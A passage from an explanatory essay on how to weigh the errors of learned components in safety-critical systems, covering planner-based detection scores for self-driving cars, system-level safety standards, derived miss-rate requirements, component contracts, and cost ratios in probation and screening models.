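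In one recording, a phantom stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. If the car is travelling at 8 m/s and the phantom is standing still 25 metres ahead, the required deceleration is 64 / (2 × 22.6), or about 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking. Across the recorded frames, the required deceleration ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 m/s². None of these values looks alarming, but over 19 seconds they add up to a 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) loss of speed. Scoring each frame separately would not show this.

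Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for criticality, so counting errors greatly overstates how many would require a strong response. The count can also rank systems wrongly. On nuScenes, CenterPoint reported 40,172 phantom cars and AB3DMOT reported 36,239, but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and the total speed lost to them was about 50 percent higher. The third system, BEVFusion, lost less than an eighth as much speed to phantoms as CenterPoint but missed more real cars than either of the others. The scores don't show which system is best, because they don't convert lost speed and emergency braking into a common unit.

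The formula makes the figures for missed objects look much more reliable than they are. Kaul and colleagues counted a missed car as critical if avoiding it required at least 4 m/s² of braking, but about 90 percent of the critical cases on nuScenes were not in the car's path, and the median distance to the side was over 20 metres. The preliminary check had let these cases through because it tested only whether two vehicles could physically meet within five seconds, without accounting for lanes or road boundaries. A stricter check kept only 2 percent of the missed objects and 1 percent of the phantom objects.

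Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify a system as safe. They say the scores cannot replace closed-loop tests, in which the system acts on its detections and its actions affect what happens next. A recording is no substitute because the recorded car never slows down for a phantom, so the formula counts the same braking again in every frame. In their results, the total for one phantom came to 200 m/s (720 km/h), far more speed than a car could lose by braking.

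### Whether training on such scores reduces collisions

If these scores identify the errors that matter, training a detector to avoid those errors should make a vehicle safer. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, tested this with a loss that gives more weight to the near side of each object, which is the part a car would hit first. The weight of a point is

(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

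For a truck 8 metres long whose centre is 10 metres ahead, with α = 4, the near end has a weight of about 7.7 and the far end about 0.26. The score therefore penalises placing the truck too far away much more than placing it too close. This is a simple distance rule and does not use a planner.

SparseDrive is an end-to-end driving system whose network also detects objects. Adding the loss to it reduced the share of planned paths that led to a collision on nuScenes from 0.111 percent to 0.086 percent with α = 2 and to 0.078 percent, about 30 percent lower, with α = 4. The nuScenes detection score fell from 52.4 to 51.5. Each figure is an average over ten training runs. As the view predicts, the plans improved even though the detector scored slightly worse by the standard measure.

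However, no car drove any of these paths. *WorkIng* (2026) defines a collision in nuScenes-style tests as a planned path crossing a labelled object in the recording. Other road users cannot react, and the car never has to recover from its own mistake. A rate of 0.1 percent on a few thousand validation samples is also only a few collisions per run, and repeating the training ten times doesn't add new scenes.

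The nuScenes collision rate also may not reflect large safety improvements. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained SparseDrive on artificially generated dangerous scenes. The model's collision rate in closed-loop simulation fell from 28.0 to 12.2 percent, but its rate on nuScenes did not change. We therefore can't infer much about real driving from a drop of 0.033 percentage points on nuScenes. Liao and colleagues' result is encouraging, but it does not yet show that training on safety-weighted scores prevents crashes.

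The same idea can guide a detector while the car is moving. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) inserts hypothetical objects into the planner's input to find where an object would change the planner's decision, and therefore where the system should look. Its closed-loop evaluation on 155 simulated routes counts missed braking and unnecessary hard braking. The paper describes the results as evidence about braking behaviour, not driving safety. Most collisions on those routes could not have been prevented by braking.

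### What a score takes from its planner

A score based on a planner can become outdated when the planner changes. Li and Yang give the example of two cars travelling at 14 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that the detector misses. The first car's planner limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, so the car needs about 30 metres to stop. The second car's planner allows 6 m/s², so it needs about 20. Under their score, a miss at 30 metres is the worst for the first car, because at 20 or 25 metres it would hit the obstacle even if the detector found it. A software update that allowed harder braking would make closer misses matter more, and the manufacturer would have to score its detectors again. Li and Yang therefore advise comparing scores only when they come from the same planner.

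The example also shows how much an error's score depends on the utility function. Detecting the obstacle at 20 metres would not prevent the collision, but braking at 4 m/s² over that distance would slow the car from 14 to 6 m/s and remove more than 80 percent of its kinetic energy. That could save the life of a person standing there. If the planner's utility function rates every collision as equally bad, the detection has no value.

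Planners also make mistakes, which affect the scores. According to Li and Yang, PKL's planner was validated on less than 200 miles of driving. QCraft's planner had far more testing, but still needed a human to intervene about once every 111 miles. When Guo and colleagues surrounded a car with phantom vehicles 3 metres away, PKL oddly gave thirty phantoms a better score than ten, perhaps because the planner no longer planned any movement. PKL's planner also receives no route, so it may lack the information to determine whether the car should turn left or right at an intersection.

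Some planners overreact to small errors. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the mistakes of real detectors, then searched for plausible mistakes that would make a planner drive badly. The mistakes they found, some of them minor, raised a learned planner's collision rate by up to 85 percent. A planner-based score would rate such errors as serious, which is correct for a car with that planner. But it might make more sense to fix the planner, and a score that attributes all the harm to the detector could lead engineers to work on the wrong component.

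The opposite mistake, giving a serious error no penalty, is more dangerous. If a planner were designed on the assumption that pedestrians never cross outside a crosswalk, it would choose the same path whether or not the detector reported someone at the kerb, so the error of missing that person would score zero. Uber's 2018 software was similar, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

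Scores that compare detected objects with true ones also give a perfect detector a perfect result, no matter what the planner then does. Such a score would show no error during the seconds when Cruise's taxi, acting on a correct prediction, accelerated towards the woman in San Francisco.

### What a score without a planner assumes

Scores that do not use a planner avoid these problems by relying on assumptions about what matters. One such score from 2021, which Li and Yang criticise, weights objects by the inverse cube of their distance. It treats a car 10 metres behind as eight times as important as one 20 metres ahead, even when the vehicle is moving forward. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out objects hidden from view and focuses on those likely to affect the car's motion. It is fair not to penalise a detector for missing what its sensors cannot detect,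 but a hidden person can still be hurt. The woman in San Francisco was partly hidden from the taxi's lidar.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in including severity. It multiplies an object's criticality, which depends mainly on the time to a possible collision, by an estimate of the injuries a collision would cause. For pedestrians, this estimate comes from accident data and uses the vehicle's speed and the person's age. The most serious error in a scene counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second most serious counts four times as much. In the paper's example, a detector misses one vehicle approaching from the left at an intersection. As the vehicle gets closer, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

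Most of these weights are a matter of judgement. A collision with a pedestrian reaches the highest severity band only if the person is more likely to die than to survive, so a 40 percent chance of death falls in a lower band. Anyone can read that rule and dispute it, which is much harder with a neural planner's preferences. The score also stays valid when the planner changes, but only because it leaves out what the planner does. Uber's detector would have received the same score with or without the one-second pause before braking.

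## The view that safety must be specified for the whole system first

Many safety engineers first state what the whole system must never do, and then work out what each part has to achieve. The three views so far start instead from a component's output and try to establish how bad a wrong one is. For Uber's test car, the requirement might have been that it must not hit anyone it could have avoided by braking. An engineer who started from that requirement would have had to examine the classifier, the rule that discarded earlier positions, the one-second pause and the inactive Volvo brakes together, because each affected whether the car braked in time.

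### Accidents in which every part works

The best-known advocate of this view is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and co-author of the STPA handbook. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument and applies it to AI. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for classifiers.) Leveson regards safety as an emergent property. It depends on how the parts interact, so nobody can determine it by examining them one at a time. Brakes that stop a car within 40 metres are safe with a sensor that detects obstacles at 60 metres but dangerous with one that detects them at 30. If the makers specified 40 metres for the brakes and 30 for the sensor, the car can hit an obstacle while both parts meet their specifications, and making either part more reliable would not help.

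Kroll and colleagues' main historical example is the Chernobyl disaster. They say investigators found no specific component that had failed and no departure from procedure. The example is less clear than they suggest, because international investigators first blamed the operators for breaking rules and only later put more of the blame on the reactor's design. A case involving a learned component fits the argument better. A US healthcare model selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, which its developers used as a stand-in for how ill the patients were. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It could have predicted every patient's costs perfectly and still have selected too few Black patients for extra care.

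Kroll and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose MCAS subsystem could push the nose down automatically. They write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities, and that the company told regulators the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the version in the MAX had important differences, which Boeing did not tell pilots about. For example, it relied on a single sensor, while the tanker's version compared two. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

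A sensor gave false readings in both crashes, so at least one part failed. But the crashes also show that a good record describes a part together with everything around it. A pedestrian detector's excellent record in cars that drive at 25 mph may be just as misleading to a manufacturer that wants to install it in cars that drive at 45 mph.

Kroll and colleagues call component tests necessary but insufficient, and object when developers present a benchmark score as evidence of safety. They extend the argument to large general-purpose models, which is more controversial. They also criticise the common practice of multiplying the small failure probabilities of individual parts, getting a negligible number and then ignoring the risk. That criticism applies to some engineers who share their view, because aviation engineers use such calculations when they turn a safety target for an aircraft into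 requirements for its parts.

### From a hazard to a requirement

After analysts identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, they rate each hazard. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a road vehicle's electronics, uses three ratings. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening ones. Exposure, from E1 to E4, describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm. Controllability, from C1 to C3, describes how hard it would be for the driver or others to prevent that harm.

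The ratings together determine a level from A, the least demanding, to D. The level can be found by adding the three digits. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while below 7 ordinary quality management is enough. For example, a driverless car might fail to brake for a pedestrian in town. A collision could kill, the situation is common and nobody is there to step in, so the ratings are S3, E4 and C3, and the level is D. With an attentive driver, controllability might improve to C2, which gives level C. If the car is also so slow that a collision would rarely be fatal, severity falls to S2 and the level to B.

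The same detector could be in all three cars, so its errors have no rating of their own. Analysts can rate the hazard before anyone has chosen a detector, but the rating depends on their assumptions about people, which can be wrong. A C2 rating for Uber's test car would have relied on its operator, who was looking towards her phone before the crash.

The next step is to allocate requirements to the parts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with a simulated delivery vehicle whose controller learns by trial and error. A hazard study found that about 20 time steps in certain zones could put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions also endangered people, because someone would have to retrieve the damaged vehicle. The resulting requirements were to spend no more than 20 steps in the zones, limit collisions,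 and reach the destination before the energy ran out in at least 60 percent of missions. Because the learned component controls the whole vehicle, the system's requirements apply to it unchanged. For a detector, engineers would have to translate them into acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives. The method assumes that the system's requirements are correct, so an oversight in the hazard study carries over to the component's requirements.

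Older safety standards offer little help with that translation. Pai explains that aviation standards set numerical limits on hardware failures but deliberately set none for software. Instead, the more serious a software failure would be, the more rigorous the process developers must follow to find and correct mistakes. This makes sense when an error comes from a fault in the code that someone can find and fix. But a learned component can run exactly as programmed and still be wrong on some share of its inputs, so its developers need to know how large a share is acceptable.

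### What newer standards add for learned components

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses part of this gap for cars. It covers hazards caused by an insufficient specification or a part's poor performance, even if nothing has broken. For example, a camera system might miss pedestrians in low sun. The 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on the period after customers start using a function. It is still the published edition, but ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

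ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses the risk of unsafe behaviour "at the vehicle level" that comes from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. According to its table of contents, it covers how to derive safety requirements for AI, how to combine numerical targets with qualitative arguments, and how to collect data from the road and reassess the safety argument after release. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. In February 2026, little more than a year after publication, ISO listed it for revision too.

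The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (level 2). In November 2025 the agency opened its first consultation on AI rules (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*), proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning at both levels, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. Reinforcement learning and generative AI are to follow.

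Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components, but points out that EASA's concept paper does not explain how to derive a performance requirement for the model from a safety target for the aircraft.

### How often a detector may miss a no-entry sign

Pai applies this to the taxiing aircraft's camera system, in which a neural network detects no-entry signs. The system warns pilots who are already watching for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in a thousand per flight hour. If nobody were watching, a missing warning would be more serious and the limit would be stricter.

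Several faults could prevent a warning, including a hardware failure or an error in the cockpit display, so the detector's errors can account for only part of the allowed failure rate. Analysts divide this rate using a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could cause an unwanted event. In this example, the tree allows missed signs to cause a failure in 4 of every 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

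The number of images the detector gets depends on the aircraft's speed and stopping distance. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by up to 6 m/s². At top speed, the aircraft therefore travels about 46 metres before the pilot brakes and another 20 metres before it stops. If the detector has to find the sign from 85 metres away, about 19 metres are left for detection, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. Pai uses 12 images, which would fit a rate of ten per second.

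Since the software needs 6 detections to confirm a sign, the warning fails if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If misses are independent, the probability of failing to confirm a sign is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. With a miss rate of 10 percent, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The other five terms add about 0.000003, for a total of 5 in 100,000. The sum reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 12.4 percent.

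Pai then connects this figure to a test in which the detector's measured miss rate must be at most 10 percent, which is 2.4 percentage points below the limit. Pai uses half of that gap, 0.012, as the tolerance and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the measured and true rates differ by more than that. With these values, Hoeffding's inequality requires 26,393 independent samples.

A detector that passes has a true miss rate of at most 11.2 percent, unless the sample was very unlucky. Pai notes that other methods would need fewer samples if their assumptions hold. The normal approximation, for instance, would need about 6,800.

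This derivation justifies requiring one error rate rather than another, which a loss function alone cannot do. It also shows how much the required rate depends on the rest of the system. The network could miss about 17 percent of images if the software required only five detections to confirm a sign, but only about 8 percent if it required seven. Requiring fewer detections would make false alarms more likely. Pai has not yet included false alarms, and the paper acknowledges that this makes its requirements too optimistic.

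### What happens when misses come together

A system that may fail only twice in 10,000 operations can tolerate a miss rate as high as 12.4 percent because the main term in the sum contains p⁷, so a small improvement in the detector greatly reduces the system's failure rate. Under the same formula, a target 100 times as strict would only lower the permitted miss rate to about 6 percent.

This depends entirely on the misses being independent, which is hard to believe of 12 images taken within 1.2 seconds. If a sign's paint has faded, it has faded in every image. The table shows four detectors that each miss about 10 percent of images. The target is a failure rate of 0.02 percent.

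| Pattern of misses | Signs not confirmed |
|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 0.005 percent |
| 1 sign in 1,000 always missed, 9.9 percent of images of other signs | 0.1 percent |
| Half of images missed in low sun (a tenth of operations), 5.6 percent otherwise | 3.9 percent |
| All 12 images missed or none | 10 percent |

When misses are wholly correlated, the system fails 500 times as often as the target allows. The 1 sign in 1,000 that the detector always misses is enough to raise the failure rate to five times the target. Such signs add only about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, far less than the tolerance of the test with 26,393 samples. Misses don't have to be perfectly correlated to cause a problem. In the low-sun case, they are independent within each kind of weather, and the failure rate is still almost 200 times the target.

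Pai concedes that the images do not meet the formula's condition, but replies that the formula only sets the requirements and that testers must then check the finished component on realistic, correlated data. Those requirements include the original limit of 2 in 10,000 and the limit on misses per image. Pai also argues that the derived figures are the minimum a component must achieve, because random misses lie between perfect detection and consistent failure.

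Checking the original limit would expose a detector that always misses certain signs, but it takes far more data. To rule out a failure rate above 2 in 10,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, testers would need about 34,500 independent approaches to signs without a single failure. If testers used all 12 images from each approach, 26,393 images would cover only about 2,200 approaches, and the images would not be independent. The figures can be called a minimum only in the sense that a detector should at least meet them. A detector whose misses occur together does worse than one with random misses at the same rate, so meeting the 12.4 percent limit does not show that the system meets its target.

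The result supports Kroll and colleagues' warning about multiplying probabilities. Engineers could still use numerical targets, but set them for whole approaches instead of single images, with separate targets for faded signs, low sun and other conditions that cause misses to occur together. This would require more testing, but it would measure the failures that matter to the crew.

### Contracts between components

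Specifying the whole system first creates difficulties for suppliers and for anyone who updates software. A company that sells detectors may not know which vehicles will use them, and a car maker that retrains its detector every month cannot realistically repeat every test of the complete car. Engineers deal with this by writing contracts for components. A contract guarantees something about a component's output as long as certain assumptions about the conditions and inputs hold. For example, a radar's contract might guarantee a distance within a given error, assuming that the vehicle ahead has a certain minimum width. The guarantee would not apply to a motorcycle narrower than that.

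*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such contracts into a guarantee for a complete system. In its main example, a car must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. The car uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a learned model. The radar's guarantee assumes that the vehicle ahead is wide enough, the laser's assumes air free of rain and snow, and the camera has no guarantee.

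When both assumptions hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading. Suppose the true distance is 30 metres and the two guaranteed sensors give 29 and 31. If the camera gives 200, the median is 31, and if it gives 0, the median is 29. The learned component needs no error rate in these conditions because none of its outputs could do harm. Vin and colleagues prove this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also prove that the controller always brakes when the measured distance is too short, and assume, as a stand-in for separate tests, that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99 percent of the time.

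The proof covers 35 percent of the simulated conditions, so the tool can spend all of its testing time on the rest. Vin and colleagues compared this with testing the whole system without contracts, and repeated the comparison for a drone that flies along a wall in wind. After eight hours of simulation, the systems met their requirements with at least these probabilities:

| | Conditions covered by proof | Testing the whole system | Testing with contracts |
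|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 35 percent | 91.55 percent | 94.59 percent |
| Drone | 53 percent | 99.61 percent | 99.81 percent |

Both methods use a confidence level of 99.8 percent for the car and 99.9 percent for the drone. For the car, 15 minutes with contracts gave a better result than eight hours without them. Writing the car's proofs by hand took a long time, but an AI coding tool wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

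The tool also avoids the mistake in the no-entry example. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

If two contracts each hold 99 percent of the time, adding their failure rates shows that both hold at the same time at least 98 percent of the time, however their failures are correlated. Correlation is dangerous mainly when a system relies on one image or sensor to make up for another, and this rule doesn't assume that such redundancy reduces the chance of failure. The guarantee weakens with every part added, and for 100 parts at 99 percent each, the lower bound is zero.

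The improvement comes from what Vin and colleagues assume about the sensors. If a manufacturer's guarantee is wrong, the result for the car is wrong too. The tool also treats the separate pieces of evidence as independent, and its guarantees apply to the simulated system, without establishing how far the real one differs. A guarantee of 94.59 percent still allows more than one failure in 20, compared with 2 in 10,000 in Pai's example. So far, the method has made testing more efficient on two simplified systems, which is useful but far from sufficient to show that a real car is safe.

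Another group has used contracts to keep an average from hiding a dangerous condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give a detector a separate guarantee for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and update it as data arrive. They tested this on a detector for road scenes. When they pooled all conditions, it found 65.3 percent of people:

| Conditions | People in the images | Estimated share detected |
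|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 24,650 | 65.3 percent |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0 percent |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1 percent |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0 percent |

In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found only 5 of 22 people. The estimate is slightly above 5/22 because the method starts at 50 percent and adjusts as evidence accumulates. Those 22 people are less than 0.1 percent of the data, so they barely affect the pooled figure. A planner that relied on the pooled figure would be badly wrong in fog, where a human supervisor would also find it hardest to notice a missed pedestrian.

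With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent. Herd and colleagues consider this wide range an advantage of their method because it shows how little data there is. An engineer could then collect more images in fog or keep the car off the road when it is foggy. The contracts still depend on identifying the conditions correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labeled some clear-day results as fog, the guarantee for fog became too optimistic. They also assume that misses within each set of conditions are independent. This is more reasonable than assuming independence across all conditions at once, but the same objection applies on a smaller scale.

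They have so far applied their method only to single components, and leave combining several contracts to future work. They doubt that anyone could build a sound statistical model of a complete vehicle. Current safety cases, the structured arguments manufacturers use to justify a system's safety, combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

### Hazards and contexts that nobody listed

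All of these methods require someone to write down hazards, conditions and assumptions in advance. Critics can fairly object that no one could list every situation in the world. Uber's engineers had not planned for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and Cruise's had evidently not planned for a person trapped under the car. A hazard analysis by the same people might have missed the same situations.

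Supporters can reply that a list of hazards can be short even if the list of situations is endless, because a hazard describes the state to avoid, not how the system got there. "The car comes too close to a person" covers someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, even if nobody thought of bicycles. This is an advantage over a cost matrix or a list of object classes. But to derive a requirement for the detector, engineers still need to know which people it will encounter, in what light and at what distance, and that list has no natural end. Drawing on Leveson, Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that designers' assumptions can easily cover fewer behaviours than the real system is capable of.

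One of their remedies is to assign particular people to question safety claims and find unsupported assumptions. They caution that appointing an official critic may achieve little. In experiments on teams, a person assigned to argue the opposite side had limited effect when the others knew it was an exercise. Before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, several engineers warned repeatedly about the cold, but the launch went ahead. A critic needs the independence and authority to stop a release, but a company under commercial pressure may not want to grant them.

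Engineers can also search for missing assumptions systematically. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, do this for an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. They describe the goal as

D, S ⊨ R

which means that, if the assumptions D about the world are true, a system built to specification S meets the requirements R. Their software generates situations within the intended conditions and looks for ones in which the car fails to brake properly. Each failure shows that an assumption was missing, a requirement was unrealistic or the system was inadequate. They do not claim to find every failure, only to keep extending the list.

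Bennaceur and colleagues' search found that the system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. One remedy they tried, a larger detector, scored 17 percent better on a standard accuracy measure, but the car still braked too late at short distances. They attribute this to slower processing, but a car at 50 km/h would travel only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds per image, so there may be another cause. Retraining the original detector on 1,000 examples of children reduced collisions in the failing situations from 100 percent to none in normal weather, while retraining on 50 failure examples made almost no difference.

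The remedy that best supports the system-first view changed the car's braking but not the detector, the component that made the errors. The car began to brake gently when the detector's confidence that a pedestrian was there reached 30 percent, and braked fully above 85 percent. Collisions with children fell from 100 percent of runs to 8 percent, or 2 in 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 26 percent, which would still be a large reduction. A car that slows down at 30 percent confidence will also brake unnecessarily more often.

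To handle situations that no search has found, the system can check its own assumptions while it is running. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that a detector's output, such as "pedestrian", should come with a contract that specifies how uncertain the output is, how long and where it is valid, and under what conditions it is reliable. If those conditions no longer hold, the detector should report "unknown", and a monitor can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Engineers then don't have to predict every unusual situation, as long as the monitor can detect that something is unusual.

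That condition is hard to meet. A monitor that measures fog and darkness will not react to an unfamiliar object on a clear day, and Zheng and colleagues accept that better perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty in an open world. The simpler controller also needs a response that is safe in a situation nobody foresaw. Stopping is often the best choice, but not on a railway crossing. Cruise's software was designed to pull over out of traffic as a precaution after a collision, and the taxi dragged the woman who was underneath it while doing so.

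## Whether people can say what each mistake costs

The first two views depend on knowing how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and training data do not contain this ratio. Developers who weight the two errors in the loss function need it before training, and users who receive probabilities need it to set a threshold. Justifying a specific ratio, such as 50 to 1, is much harder than writing one down.

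One reason is that the harm from a miss depends on what a correct forecast would have changed. Suppose a probation department closely supervises anyone whom a model forecasts to commit murder, and that this supervision prevents one murder in 20. The other 19 would happen whether or not the model flagged the person, so on average 20 misses lead to one additional murder. To estimate the harm from the model's mistakes, someone would have to know how well the supervision works as well as how bad a murder is.

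Misses and false alarms also tend to harm different people. A missed offender harms victims and their community. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) points out that unnecessary probation or placement, the result of a false alarm, can disrupt someone's education, make their job less secure and make them more likely to return to the justice system.

Even one person's answer can change with the wording. In an experiment that Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues published in 1982, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery had better long-term results but a higher risk of early death. Radiation was chosen by 18 percent of people when the researchers gave the figures as chances of survival, and by 44 percent when they gave the same figures as chances of dying.

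### Ten to one in Philadelphia

In 2005 Philadelphia's probation department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which people under its supervision would commit murder. It supervised about 50,000 people, typically 150 to 200 per officer, and wanted to concentrate on the few who were most dangerous. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, describe how they obtained the costs for their model.

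In several conversations with the researchers, the department's officials treated missing a murderer as a very serious error. False positives did not worry them much, because the main consequence was more intensive services, which might be a good idea anyway. When pressed for a number, they broadly agreed that a missed murderer was 10 times as bad as a false positive. Varying that ratio from 7 to 12 changed the results too little for anyone to express misgivings.

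Taken literally, 10 to 1 means that missing a murderer is only as bad as supervising ten people more closely than necessary. That could make sense if supervision rarely prevents murders, but Berk and colleagues report no such reasoning. The officials may simply have meant that they would accept about ten false alarms for each miss, which is how the researchers used the number. They adjusted the model until its errors occurred in roughly that proportion, and then tested it on 33,190 other cases:

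| | Charged with murder or attempted murder | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

Seed (2009), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, objected that how often two errors occur is different from how much they cost. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold rule is to flag anyone whose probability of committing the crime is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, but only 6 percent of the people the model flagged were charged. At that ratio, the model's 2,193 false alarms and 198 misses cost 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173 units, while flagging nobody would have meant 345 misses, costing 10 × 345 = 3,450. The department would therefore have done better without the model at the officials' own ratio. The model becomes worthwhile only if a miss costs at least about 15 times as much as a false alarm.

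Seed suggested that the officials' ratio might be too low, and he did not recommend flagging nobody. He also took a false positive to mean keeping someone in prison needlessly, whereas the department planned only closer supervision. Prison does far more harm to the person, so the same 10 to 1 ratio would treat a murder as much more harmful under Seed's reading than under the department's. The ratio's meaning is therefore unclear unless everyone agrees on what follows each forecast.

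*Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes a series of broader models that the department used next. "High risk" now meant a forecast of any serious offence within two years, including robbery, aggravated assault and sexual crimes. The department's leaders had calculated that staff could supervise at most about 15 percent of cases at that level. They initially set the cost ratio at 10, but the resulting model put far more people than that in the high-risk group. After several more attempts, the researchers built a model that fitted the limit. It produced 11,700 false positives and 4,468 misses in the data used to build it. Barnes and Hyatt give its cost ratio as 2.6, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of misses.

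The leaders probably changed their answer because they had learned how many staff the first one would require, not because they had come to regard serious crime as only a quarter as bad. There is a reasonable argument for letting staffing affect the ratio, because once officers are fully occupied, each false positive takes their time away from someone more dangerous. But the ratio then reflects the department's budget as well as the harm of its mistakes, and it should change whenever the department hires more officers.

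Researchers have used quite different ratios for other forecasts. In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021), stakeholders considered missing a violent offender five times as bad as a false alarm. For defendants who might fail to appear in court, *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) instead treats a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss, partly because defendants awaiting trial have not been convicted and some ways of monitoring them may be illegal. The authors chose this ratio as an illustration broadly consistent with stakeholders' preferences. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) reports that the cost ratio often changes forecasts dramatically.

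### The most dangerous error in Durham

Durham Constabulary, an English police force, worked with University of Cambridge researchers on a similar model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It forecast whether someone in custody would commit a serious offence, only lesser offences or none over the next two years. Those forecast to commit only lesser offences could be eligible for a programme offering an alternative to prosecution.

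The force decided that the worst mistake would be to rate someone as low risk who then committed a serious offence. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* reports the developers' claim that the system was 98 percent accurate at avoiding this error. That figure does not count serious offenders whom the model rated as moderate risk. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) report in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that, in a test on almost 15,000 custody events from 2013, HART correctly identified only 52.7 percent of those who went on to commit serious offences, compared with 72.6 percent in the data used to build the model.

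The balance between errors also changed. In the original data, the model wrongly rated 2.8 people as high risk for each serious offender it failed to rate as high risk. In the 2013 test, the ratio was 2.2, so the model had become less cautious. But the ratio for extreme errors alone, where the model confused high risk with low, rose from 2.2 to about 3.1, which makes the model look more cautious. Even if the police had chosen exactly the right ratio, building it into the model did not ensure the same ratio in use.

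Oswald and colleagues propose a checklist for police forces that use such tools. The checklist covers whether a force can justify its percentages of false positives and false negatives, and why it takes any precautionary approach to false negatives. This would at least make the choice visible, though the force would still have to find the right numbers.

### How many false positives patients say they would accept

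In medical screening, people should find it easier to say how much worse one mistake is than the other, because the same person could experience either. In 2000 Lisa Schwartz and colleagues published a survey of 479 US women about mammography. Sixty-three percent thought 500 or more false positives were reasonable for each life saved, and 37 percent would tolerate 10,000 or more.

Real screening programmes produce far fewer false positives. The Swedish trial's group with AI support had about 2.3 for each cancer found at screening. This is not directly comparable with the number the women would accept per life saved, since finding a cancer does not always save a life. But even if only one detected cancer in 20 led to a life saved, the trial would have had about 46 false positives per life saved, less than a tenth of what most of the women said they would accept.

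Darren Boone and colleagues compared patients with professionals in a 2013 experiment on CT colonography, a scan for bowel cancer. Participants chose between a standard scan and an enhanced one that would find an additional 10 percent of cancers but wrongly flag more healthy people. The researchers varied the number of extra false positives to find how many would make each person switch to the standard scan.

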